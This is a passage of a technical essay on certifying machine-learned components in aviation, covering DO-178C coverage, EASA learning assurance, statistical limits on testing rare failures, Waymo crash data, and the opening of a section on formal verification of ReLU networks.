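The program that runs the runway network is short and repeats the same arithmetic for every layer, so processing a single photograph executes practically every line. The few decisions in the code test whether a loop has finished or, in many networks, whether a number is above zero. One image produces thousands of these numbers, some above zero and some below, so both outcomes occur. A handful of images could therefore satisfy even the Level A coverage rule.

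Replacing the trained weights with random numbers might make the network put the runway in the wrong place, but it would not change the coverage result. In the radio receiver, programmers write different behaviours as different lines of code, so an unexecuted line may show that nobody tested the weak-signal warning. The network's behaviours all share the same lines and differ only in the weights. Counting how many units the tests activate would give a measure that depends on the weights, but a unit can become active for many unrelated reasons.

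In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) store the weights in a data file separate from the program, so they can retrain the network without redoing the evidence about the code. This is sensible engineering, but that evidence would hold equally well for useless weights within the permitted limits.

### Exceptions to the argument

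The second premise depends on the development assurance level. At Level D, DO-178C requires tests against the high-level requirements but does not require applicants to trace the source code or measure its coverage. A Level D network therefore loses little of the usual evidence. The difficulty starts at Level C, where applicants must trace the code and execute every statement in tests, and increases at Levels B and A.

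The third premise also has exceptions, because some developers use a network to compress a function they already have in full. ACAS X, a new family of systems for avoiding mid-air collisions, takes its advice from precomputed tables. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, note that one of these tables exceeds 2 gigabytes even after a roughly 180-fold reduction, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. At the German Aerospace Center (DLR), they trained small networks to reproduce the advice in simplified, open-source versions of the tables. They then compared each network's output with every entry and put the entries it got wrong, at most 3% in the best designs, into a correction table that the system checks first.

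In that case the original table is the requirement, and the check covers every grid point in it. The check does not cover whether the table gives good advice or what happens between the points. Nobody could write such a table for the runway camera. If its colour images have 224 by 224 pixels and 256 levels for each of three colours, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits.

### A performance target as a requirement

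The camera's developers could instead require the network to place all four corners within two pixels in 99.9% of images from its operational design domain. Testers can check this requirement, and safety engineers can derive it from the hazard assessment by converting pixels into metres. SAE International and EUROCAE favour this approach and state in their slides that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

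An overall percentage target doesn't specify which images may fail. If one runway accounts for one approach in a thousand, the network could misread it every time and still meet the target, giving bad guidance to every crew that lands there. A radio receiver's permitted error, by contrast, applies to each input. Separate targets for different runways, distances and light conditions would help, but only with the differences that somebody thought to list.

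A performance target is a real requirement on the component as a whole, but it can't replace the detailed requirements that programmers work from, because nobody can break it down into requirements on individual weights.

### Data as a requirement

Each labelled image specifies what the network should do with one input, so it could count as a small requirement. The collision-avoidance tables show that this works when the examples cover every case. Runway photographs will never cover every case, and between the examples the network's design and training determine outputs that no one has reviewed.

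Treating labels as requirements also makes labelling mistakes hard to catch. At some airports the landing threshold lies well beyond the start of the tarmac. If the people labelling the images consistently mark the start of the tarmac instead, the network will learn to guide aircraft to land short of the threshold. It will still pass its tests, because the test labels contain the same mistake. Somebody has to validate the labels against what pilots need, just as engineers validate written requirements.

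Data might also help to define the conditions of use. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that experts often leave these descriptions incomplete, since the ways in which conditions such as weather interact are almost impossible to define beforehand. They propose building the domain from recorded samples. Each sample xᵢ gets a score αᵢ(x) that falls from 1 towards 0 as a new condition x moves away from it, and the scores combine as

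α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)).

A condition is inside the domain if α(x) reaches a set threshold. This usefully keeps the component close to conditions its developers have recorded. But a domain defined from the data can't show which conditions the data lack. If nobody recorded approaches in low sun, the domain will exclude them, and somebody must still decide whether an aircraft with that restriction is worth using.

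### The comparison with a pilot's licence

Authorities already license pilots, although nobody knows which of a pilot's neurons judge the height at which to raise the nose for landing. Examiners rely on written exams, logged hours and a flight test. A neural network could arguably be examined in the same way.

An examiner can conclude a lot from a short test because people resemble one another. Someone who lands well at three airports will almost certainly recognise a runway with fresh paint. We can't assume the same of a network, because its output can sometimes change a great deal when an image changes in ways a person would hardly notice. A network's blind spot is also present in every aircraft of the type, whereas a pilot's affects only the aircraft that pilot is flying. No one expects a pilot to make a dangerous mistake less than once in a billion hours, and airlines guard against such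 mistakes with a second pilot, instruments, warnings and regular retesting.

The comparison does support the narrower claim that an authority could accept evidence of performance for a learned component if its mistakes would do limited harm or somebody could catch them in time. Pilot licences have limits too, and a newly qualified private pilot generally may not fly in cloud or carry paying passengers. Regulators are taking roughly this approach with learned components by starting with the less critical functions.

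### What is lost

DO-178C is only one acceptable method, so an applicant could try to reach the same ends without tracing. The FAA, NASA and industry experts tried to state those ends in general terms as the Overarching Properties, which NASA's Holloway explains in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019). A product should have three of them, whatever method its developers use:

- Intent: the written description of the intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want.
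- Correctness: the implementation matches that description under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect.

For the runway network, some of the evidence for intent is still available, because engineers can write down what the component is for, how accurate it must be and where it must work. But the finer details, such as what counts as the corner of a runway half covered in snow, are in the labels, which reviewers cannot read as a specification.

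A runway-detection network is correct only if two claims hold. The first is that the aircraft's computer calculates what the trained network specifies, which engineers can show in much the same way as they verify ordinary software. The second is that the network finds runways throughout its operating domain, which they can only test on a sample of cases.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a learned function. Developers can delete a stray line of conventional code or show that it is harmless. If the runway network has learned to use a road beside the runway as a cue, that shortcut may be spread over the same weights that detect the runway's edges, so there is no separate part to remove. Tests at airports without such a road could expose the shortcut, but only if someone thinks to run them.

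### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's substitute is learning assurance. Its 2024 concept paper adapts the definition of development assurance to require that developers find and correct errors in the learning process. The component must also meet its requirements, generalise, and remain robust.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. Requirements run down the left arm to the code, and tests run up the right arm, each checking the requirements at the same level on the left. EASA puts two Vs side by side to make a W. The first V runs down through data and training, then up to verification of the trained model. The second runs down through implementation, then up to verification on the aircraft's hardware. Conventional methods still apply to the system around the component and to any ordinary software inside it.

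EASA separates the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the learned component. For the camera, the system's domain might include visibility, time of day and runway length. The component's domain adds sensor-related factors such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. It may be narrower than the system's domain if the network does badly in some conditions. One limit can also depend on another. For example, low sun might be acceptable only on a dry runway. Experts then review the ranges and the links between them.

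The concept paper gives little guidance on how to draw up such a list. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) suggests describing how people will use the system, tabulating its operating conditions, dividing it into functions, and deriving the component's domain from the results. It also warns that carmakers apply the term "operational design domain" to the whole vehicle, where EASA would use "operational domain".

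According to mefby's independent guide *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA describes the two domains as a "proxy" for traceability in the newer draft of the concept paper. The proxy is much weaker than traceability because it can establish that an output arose under the declared conditions, but not what the output should have been, which a traced requirement specifies.

**Data requirements.** Developers must next set requirements for the data. EASA lists relevance, origin, accuracy, resolution, labelling quality, protection against corruption, completeness, and independence between data sets. For the runway camera, an error of more than two pixels can matter a great deal, so the labels must be much more accurate than that.

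**Collection and checks.** The team collects and labels the data, then checks them against these requirements. One method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into boxes and count the examples in each. Ten bands each for distance, sun angle, haze, runway wetness and angle of approach would make 100,000 boxes, and the image backgrounds add variety that nobody can list. EASA accepts that assessing completeness takes several methods and much expert judgement.

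The data must be both representative and complete, but these aims conflict. A representative set contains rare conditions about as often as they occur in service, so it may have almost no examples of a wet runway in low sun. Adding many rare cases distorts the estimate of average performance. Developers can weight the results or test the rare conditions separately, but they have to state which they have done.

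The team divides the data into three sets. It fits the weights to the training set, compares candidate networks on the validation set, and keeps the test set apart for verification. For safety-related uses, the test set should share no data points with the other two. Taken literally, this would allow nearly identical consecutive frames from one landing approach to go into different sets. Splitting by approach, or better by airport, would be a much harder test. EASA also says the test set should ideally come from real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate. The simulated and satellite images that Valentin and colleagues used at Stanford would therefore make a poor test set by themselves.

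Before training, developers record the network's architecture, the loss function, how they will set the initial weights, and the performance they expect. Afterwards, they keep the training curves and show that they can reproduce the process. They must also confirm that the system can't learn in service, because EASA does not yet accept systems that do.

During model verification, engineers run the frozen network on the test set and pass the result to the safety assessment. They test the network against its requirements and check that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, don't change its output too much. They also test it with fog, snow, inputs from outside the domain and images designed to mislead it. EASA also asks for a numerical bound on generalisation, though it concedes that the theoretical bounds for large networks are often too loose to be useful. If the network fails and the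 team changes the data or settings, it may need a new test set, because it has begun to fit the network to the old one.

A network trained on large computers must then run on a small computer in the aircraft. Developers convert the model file, sometimes remove weights or store them with fewer digits, and compile the result. Each change can alter the outputs. EASA expects applicants to identify each change, assess its effect, and set requirements for memory, running time and permitted differences from the trained model.

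The team then repeats the test-set evaluation on the network as implemented on the target hardware and compares its outputs with those of the trained model. Rounding differences, too little memory or a slow processor may show up only at this stage. Finally, engineers verify the component within its system against the original requirements.

These steps catch many errors, such as a test set contaminated with training images, but they do not link the network's weights to its requirements. They give an authority evidence that developers built the network carefully and that it performed well on a sample.

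### Estimating a helicopter's weight

Valot works at Airbus Helicopters, and the weight estimator is a joint project with the French research centre ONERA. Helicopters have no sensor to weigh them in flight, so operators add up the empty weight, crew, fuel and load, and use a deliberately pessimistic figure. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and help maintenance staff calculate the remaining life of parts.

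The network reads 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power. It takes 25 readings at half-second intervals during take-off and produces one weight. Valot and colleagues assume that a safety assessment has assigned the function to Level C. They explain that no obvious formula connects the inputs to the weight, so they can't specify the right output for a given input. They set statistical requirements instead.

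| Measure | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, as a share of maximum take-off weight | Below 3% | 1.9% |
| Share of the variation in weight that the model explains (R²) | Above 80% | 84.9% |
| Average error at the upper end of a 99% confidence interval | Below 3.15% | Below 2% |
| R² at the lower end of a 99% confidence interval | Above 76% | Above 82.8% |

For the confidence intervals they used bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the test errors, here 10,000 times, and seeing how much the averages vary. They also calculated how many test samples they needed to pin down the average error to within 5%:

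n > (2.576 × σ / (0.05 × average error))²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. This gave 1,811 samples, and they had 2,110. (Both errors in the formula appear to be on the model's internal scale, which runs from 0 at empty weight to 1 at maximum weight. The average error there would be about 0.06.) The calculation treats the samples as independent and assumes that future take-offs will resemble them.

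The network met all four requirements comfortably. But for a six-tonne helicopter, an average error of 1.9% is about 114 kg, more than the weight of a typical passenger, and some errors will be larger. The average also treats overestimates and underestimates alike. If the weight is underestimated, a terrain-warning system may overpredict how well the helicopter can climb and warn too late. An overestimate would more likely cause a needless alarm. An applicant who wanted to use the estimate for warnings would need a separate limit on underestimates, which these requirements do not include.

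The work on implementation is more conclusive. Valot and colleagues required the network on the aircraft's computer to match the trained network's output bit for bit. They tried nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format on two types of avionics processor, and eight matched on every test input. The ninth used an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two, and it also matched once they told the compiler not to use that instruction. An exact match lets them count test results from the training computer as evidence about the aircraft's computer.

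They also redesigned the network so that its intermediate values stay within fixed limits, and used a formal method to show that these values can't overflow. Their requirement for numerical stability is that the smallest possible change in the inputs must never move the output by more than a thousandth of its range. This requirement covers all inputs, but their evidence is statistics from sampled inputs, which support a claim only about most of them.

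Written limits reject inputs outside the operational design domain, and a second learned model is supposed to recognise unfamiliar combinations within those limits. This model uses unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. The draft industry standard does not cover unsupervised learning, and EASA will initially accept it only at Level D. If the Level C estimate depends on the second model to reject bad inputs, the applicant will need another method or argument.

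### As far as Level C

In their paper on collision avoidance, Christensen and colleagues put the state of the art at Level C. They cite demonstrations at that level for selected applications, including a network that classifies runway signs, and say that higher levels need dedicated methods. The demonstrations show how an applicant might comply, but they are not approvals.

EASA sets the same limit. In its 2024 paper, it says it will initially accept supervised learning only where no part of the learned component needs Level A or B, because methods for meeting several of the harder objectives don't yet exist. Applicants can sometimes lower the level of one part by adding independent protection elsewhere in the system, but EASA doesn't currently allow this for parts inside a learned component. So the runway camera could not guide an autopilot to the ground in cloud if an unnoticed error would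 be catastrophic. It might qualify as an extra check in clear weather if the safety assessment found its failure would be no worse than major.

### EASA's AI levels and the state of the rules

EASA also classifies AI by how much authority people hand over to it. The current scheme runs from Level 0 to Level 3, and the 2024 paper subdivides Levels 1 to 3.

| AI level | What the system does | How a runway camera might fit |
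|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorts stored images after the flight |
| 1A | Enhances what a person perceives | Outlines the runway on a display |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Recommends abandoning the approach |
| 2A and 2B | Acts automatically under human oversight, in cooperation (2A) or closer collaboration (2B) | Steers through the autopilot while the pilot supervises |
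| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person able to step in | Lands the aircraft under remote supervision |
| 3B | Decides and acts without human supervision | Lands the aircraft with nobody supervising |

These AI levels are separate from development assurance levels. A display at AI Level 1A may still need development assurance Level A if crews rely on it to land in cloud.

None of the three main documents on learned components was in force as a final rule or standard in early December 2026. NPA 2025-07, the notice of proposed amendment in which EASA set out its specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, is the furthest along in lawmaking. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that it covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not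 yet published its responses in September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). EASA plans a second proposal to adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The planned changes extend well beyond aircraft design to include, according to EASA, rules on aircrew, air traffic controllers and aerodromes.

EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, AI that reasons from explicit rules and knowledge, and AI Level 3. EASA took comments until 12 August, and its consultation page still lists the document as proposed. A concept paper shows applicants what EASA is likely to expect, but it isn't law. The limits in the 2024 paper might change when EASA finalises the new text.

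The industry standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025 the working group was going through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only components up to Level C that are trained by supervised learning and stop learning before they enter service. SAE International and EUROCAE have left out human factors and information security. Reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

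Applicants do not have to wait for all this, because an authority can write special conditions for a particular project. EASA said in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already using its concept papers this way in certification projects. The UK CAA took the same route with *Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, on the grounds that the existing specifications for smaller aeroplanes do not deal adequately with machine learning. Such conditions let a project go ahead, but the applicant and the authority have to agree case by case on how much evidence is enough.

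## How much confidence testing can give

A test of the runway network produces a count of failures, but the authority wants to know how often the network will fail in service. Estimating that rate from the count requires a calculation and some assumptions, and the calculation limits how rare a failure testing can rule out.

Suppose a test ends without a failure, and the applicant claims with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. The claim means that if the rate were as high as that figure, a test of this length would produce at least one failure 95% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the figure. To claim that, the applicant would also have to state how likely various rates seemed before the test.

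### The failure-free testing rule

A program normally gives the same output whenever it starts in the same state and receives the same input, so it may seem odd to give it a failure rate at all. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA, explain that the randomness comes from outside, because the world feeds the program an unpredictable sequence of inputs. If each input has a small probability p of causing a failure, and the program handles K inputs an hour, then

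P(no failure in t hours) = (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ e^(−λt),

where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below λ, the applicant needs a test so long that a system failing at rate λ would get through it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 1 − C gives

t = −ln(1 − C) / λ.

For 95% confidence, the factor −ln(0.05) is about 3, so demonstrating a failure rate no higher than one per billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure. The table applies this rule to the numerical targets for airliners.

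| Target rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed at 95% confidence | Time for 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (minor) | 3,000 | 4 days |
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

A single failure during the test raises the last figure to about 4.7 billion hours. A determined manufacturer could therefore show through testing that it meets the target for a major condition, but not the target for a catastrophic condition.

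Even these totals are optimistic, because the rule assumes that test conditions resemble those in service, that the system stays the same throughout, and that somebody notices every failure.

### Attempts to shorten the test

Testers normally fix the faults they find, so the rate of improvement might predict how reliable a program will become. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the probability that an input would cause a failure was 0.98 after the first repair and less than 0.001 after the sixth. They calculated that, if this trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program failed less than once in a billion ten-hour flights, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

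They found one exception, for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day in service and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testers could reach the same target in about 16 months. A flight-control program receives at least ten inputs a second, which rules this out.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from an observer's prior beliefs about the failure rate and updates them with the test result. For an observer with no useful prior beliefs, they derived

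P(no failure in the next t hours | none in the first t₀) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

An observer who starts without strong beliefs about a program's reliability, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, should give it a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. To have the same confidence in a billion hours of operation, the observer must first see a billion hours without a failure. Less testing is enough only if the observer starts with strong beliefs about the program's reliability, and somebody has to justify those beliefs.

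A good development process is one possible justification, but a short run of successes supports only a modest belief. If all n products of a method have been sufficiently reliable, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the probability that the next one will be too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is a one in twelve chance that the next product will not be reliable enough.

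Both papers show that nobody can establish such low failure rates by watching the software run, not that airborne software is unsafe. This supports the FAA's choice to ask for rigour instead of a failure rate, but Littlewood and Strigini dislike that inference. Looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that others were citing arguments like theirs to defend certification without numbers. They wanted applicants to state how much confidence the evidence supports, even when the answer is embarrassing. They also denied having set any universal limit, since what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) agrees that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

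### Counting miles instead of hours

Cars have a less demanding benchmark than airliners, because human drivers crash far more often, but the arithmetic is the same. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

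That is the minimum, since it assumes no deaths. To estimate a rate to within a fraction δ at 95% confidence, testers need to observe about (1.96/δ)² events. For a precision of 20%, that means 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND and others for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution.

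Ten years later, Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, has driven about that far. It has published an analysis of 271.3 million miles driven without a human at the wheel through June 2026. The analysis compares Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for which parts of each city its cars use most.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
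|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The injury result is strong. It rests on about 180 crashes, enough by Kalra and Paddock's formula to estimate Waymo's injury crash rate to within about 15%. The human rate is less certain because many drivers never report their crashes. Waymo adjusts the human rate upward, on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The airbag comparison has no such adjustment and shows almost the same reduction as the main result.

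Outside researchers have found something similar. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. Its researchers decided for themselves which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police, but they relied on Waymo for the mileage. Companies need not disclose their mileage, and only Waymo did, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo’s competitors.

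The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and tired ones, so it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. It also covers only surface streets in places with little snow, not freeways, where Waymo has since paused its driverless rides.

### Why the mileage does not settle deaths

Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and the American traffic death rate has risen a little since they wrote. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo researchers, gives the 2024 rate as 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate the rule requires only 250 million miles, so Waymo might seem to have met it.

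Waymo would have passed only if nobody had died, but the published table combines deaths with serious injuries. The combined category contains about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The upper 95% limit on Waymo's rate of fatal crashes would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal, and about 2.9 if all three were. The national death rate lies between these limits, so the conclusion could depend on whether any of the three was fatal. There may also be more crashes in this category, because Waymo lists a crash's severity as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

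The national rate is a poor benchmark here because it includes freeways and country roads, and because it counts deaths, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles' involvement in crashes. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Given the large drop in serious crashes, a higher death rate seems unlikely to me, but this assumes that the cars' rare fatal mistakes resemble their common minor ones.

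### What a software update does to older miles

The 271 million miles also come from many versions of the software. Pooling them is reasonable for judging how the service as a whole has affected road safety. But an authority deciding on the next version needs to know the safety of that version, which has driven none of those miles.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that evidence from before a repair doesn't simply carry over, because the repair may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be than the one it replaced. The only direct way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the changed program for a long time without failure. With conventional software, engineers can trace which parts a change affects and argue that the rest behaves as before. Retraining a network can alter every weight, which makes that argument much harder.

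Suppose one version drives 25 million miles before another replaces it. Even if no one dies, the rule of three bounds its death rate only at about 12 per 100 million miles, ten times the national average. Injury crashes are more frequent and so provide better evidence. At Waymo's past rate, the version would have about 17, so a large increase would probably show, but only after passengers had been exposed to the added risk. Waymo therefore bases its decision to release a version on a separate safety case, and uses the mileage afterwards to check whether that process is working.

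### A held-out test of the runway network

Testing a component takes much less time than testing a vehicle, since a computer can process thousands of stored images in minutes. In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list generalisation, robustness and valid data among the evidence needed for a frozen network. They leave open how much evidence would be enough for a given level of criticality.

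Hoeffding's inequality gives one answer for generalisation. Let q be the network's true error rate and q̂ the share of n test images it gets wrong. If the images are independent draws from the conditions of service, then

P(|q̂ − q| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 images, ε is about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. A network that misplaces the runway in 1% of the test images could therefore have a true error rate of about 2.4%. Because ε shrinks only with the square root of n, narrowing the margin to a hundredth of a percentage point would take about 184 million images.

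The inequality holds for any error rate, so it is loose when errors are rare. If the network makes no errors on the 10,000 images, the failure-free rule gives a much tighter upper limit of 3 in 10,000. But with a camera that takes 20 images a second, the network could still make an error about every three minutes, or roughly once per approach.

Both calculations also require that nobody used the test images to choose the network. If the developers try 100 networks on the same images and keep the best, the margin grows from 1.4 to about 2 points, because one of them may have done well by luck. Generalisation bounds extend this reasoning to every network that training could have produced, so that developers can draw conclusions from the training data itself. For M possible networks, the margin becomes

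ε = √(ln(2M / 0.05) / 2n).

A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has up to 2^(32,000,000) possible settings. With 100,000 training images, ε, the bound on the gap between training error and true error, is more than 10, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. This is why EASA finds theoretical bounds too loose for large networks, although more refined bounds use a less crude count of the possible settings.

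### Why successive frames fail together

An occasional bad image need not endanger anyone. The autopilot could ignore a sudden jump in position and respond only if three images in a row agreed. If the network errs on one image in 1,000, an applicant might multiply the probabilities:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁹.

This turns a result that testers can obtain in an afternoon into one that would otherwise take three billion trials. The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent, and successive frames show nearly the same scene. If glare hides the threshold in one image, it will probably hide it a twentieth of a second later. Suppose that after one error the next image has a 90% chance of being wrong too. The probability of three errors in a row is then

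1/1,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁴,

about 800,000 times higher than the applicant claimed. Ignoring isolated jumps still helps against random sensor noise, which does vary from frame to frame.

The same dependence reduces the value of the test set. Ten recorded approaches of 1,000 frames each contain 10,000 images but only ten combinations of runway, weather and light. If the approaches are independent but the frames within each are not, it is safest to treat each approach as a single observation. Hoeffding's margin then grows from 1.4 to 43 percentage points.

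Using two different networks, built by separate teams, doesn't make their failures independent either. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. If 1% of images are hard, and each network errs on a tenth of the hard ones and none of the rest, each has an overall error rate of one in 1,000. Multiplying those rates suggests that both will err on the same image once in a million images, but the real figure is 1% × 1/10 × 1/10, or once in 10,000. In experiments with conventional programs, a second version similarly improved reliability by much less than independence would imply.

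An applicant could measure the joint failure rate instead of assuming it, but showing that joint failures are as rare as one in a billion takes as much testing as showing the same failure rate for a single system.

### Changed conditions and rare events

A test result applies to the mixture of conditions in the test. Scanlon and colleagues describe how this mixture changed for an automated driving service in San Francisco. During early testing, the cars drove in areas where human crash rates were below the county average. After the commercial launch, they moved towards denser districts, and the human crash rate for their mix of streets rose to more than 30% above the county's. Projecting the cars' early crash rate onto the later service would have predicted too few crashes, even if the software had been equally good throughout.

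Suppose that 10 of the runway camera's 10,000 independent test images show a wet runway in low sun, and the network gets all ten right. At 95% confidence, its error rate in those conditions could still be as high as 26%. This hardly affects the overall error rate while such conditions make up a thousandth of approaches. But if an airline starts flying to a coastal airport where they make up a twentieth of approaches, they alone could raise the error rate there to 1.3%, even though the network hasn't changed.

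Collecting more images of wet runways would fix that gap. A large number of situations, each too rare to appear in the test, is harder to deal with. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large conventional systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Testers would be unlikely to find any given one of these faults, but a fleet with thousands of copies would keep encountering them. A runway camera may face many similarly rare situations, such as a solar farm beside the threshold or a half-removed set of old markings.

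### Combining tests with prior evidence

Testing alone can't show that a system meets the strictest targets, so an assessor might combine test results with evidence from development. Conservative Bayesian inference combines the two without requiring a full set of prior beliefs. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

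For example, let θ be the assessor's probability that the system has no dangerous faults at all. If it does have some, the assessor need not say how often they cause failures. The most damaging assumption is a failure rate of around one per test period, since a much higher rate would probably have shown up and a much lower one would matter less. After t hours without a failure, the expected failure rate is then at most

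(1 − θ) / (θ × e × t), where e ≈ 2.718.

The result depends heavily on θ. With θ at 90%, bringing the expected rate down to one in a billion hours takes about 41 million hours. With Rushby's rough guess for Level A software, a one in ten thousand chance of imperfection, it takes about 37,000. (These are averages over the assessor's uncertainty, so they are not directly comparable with the 95% limits above.)

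In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini favour this use of development evidence, using the same reasoning as Rushby's argument about perfection. They too find little hard evidence of how well good practice works, so the value of θ rests largely on judgement.

The approach suits the radio receiver's software better than the camera's network. Developers usually know that a vision network gets some test images wrong, so nobody expects it to be perfect. With θ near zero, the formula gives almost no help. An assessor could instead state a probability that the failure rate is below some small figure, but the usual grounds for doing so include traceability, which a learned component lacks. The method may work better for a complete system in which other equipment catches the network's mistakes.

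### Simulation

A thousand computers, each simulating flight at a hundred times real speed, would cover three billion flight hours in about three and a half years. Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. They add that the doubt is then about whether to trust the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether each output was right.

When the input comes from a camera, the simulator must also reproduce whatever causes the network to make errors in flight, such as lens flare or sensor noise. An artificial scene may lack these and still look convincing to a person. Developers can check the simulator by flying real approaches and repeating them in simulation. But even if 1,000 independent approaches show no important disagreement, under the failure-free rule there could still be one in up to 0.3% of approaches. Any claim below that level depends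 on an argument about the simulator's physics, however many billions of hours the simulator has run.

Simulation is more convincing for finding faults, because developers can often confirm a suspected failure with a real camera. It also lets them study events too rare to wait for. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. Such reconstructions are useful evidence about known kinds of crash, but they can't reveal new kinds the software might cause.

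### Completeness of the data

Regulators have also looked for better ways to judge the data. EASA's Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP), funded by the European Union's Horizon Europe programme, examined data completeness and generalisation. In its 2024 guidance, EASA planned to use the results to add to its accepted ways of showing compliance.

A completeness measure can't detect a condition that nobody thought to list. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, found that developers need better methods for managing uncertainty in machine-learning models.

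## Proving properties of a neural network and inspecting how it works

Testing only samples a network's inputs, so no practical amount of it can rule out failures as rare as one in a billion hours. A formal proof can cover every input in a region at once. For a network f, a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, it establishes that

f(x) is in Y for every x in X.

Engineers call the software that does this a verifier. It usually searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If the verifier can rule out every such input, the property holds. If it finds one, engineers can check it by running the network on that input. The result applies to one frozen set of weights, so a retrained network needs a new proof.

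### Splitting the question into cases

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs, passes the total on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is linear on either side of zero. Once a verifier has assumed which side of zero each unit's total is on, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve quickly.

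Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

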